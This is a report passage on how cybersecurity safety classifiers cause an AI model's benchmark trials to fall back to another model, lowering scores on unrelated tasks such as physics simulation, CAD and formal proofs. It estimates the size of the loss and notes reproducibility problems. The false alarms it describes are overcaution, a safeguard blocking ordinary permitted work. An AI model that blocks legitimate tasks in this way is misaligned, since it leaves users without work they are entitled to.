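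False alarms can also lower scores on work unrelated to the danger. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench fell back to Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5. On a newer version of the benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, which is the same model, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. paddo points out that the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, not cybersecurity.

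That 5.1-point gap is a rough estimate of how much the safeguards lower the score. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to ten points. Anthropic also says the test used an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so the loss may be smaller in the released product.

Results are still hard to reproduce despite the notices. When Claude Code switched models during the June tests, it recorded the change in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

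Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so a score applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. Fable 5 was answering "What is protein?" normally by the time Understanding AI published its article, at most a few days after the launch.
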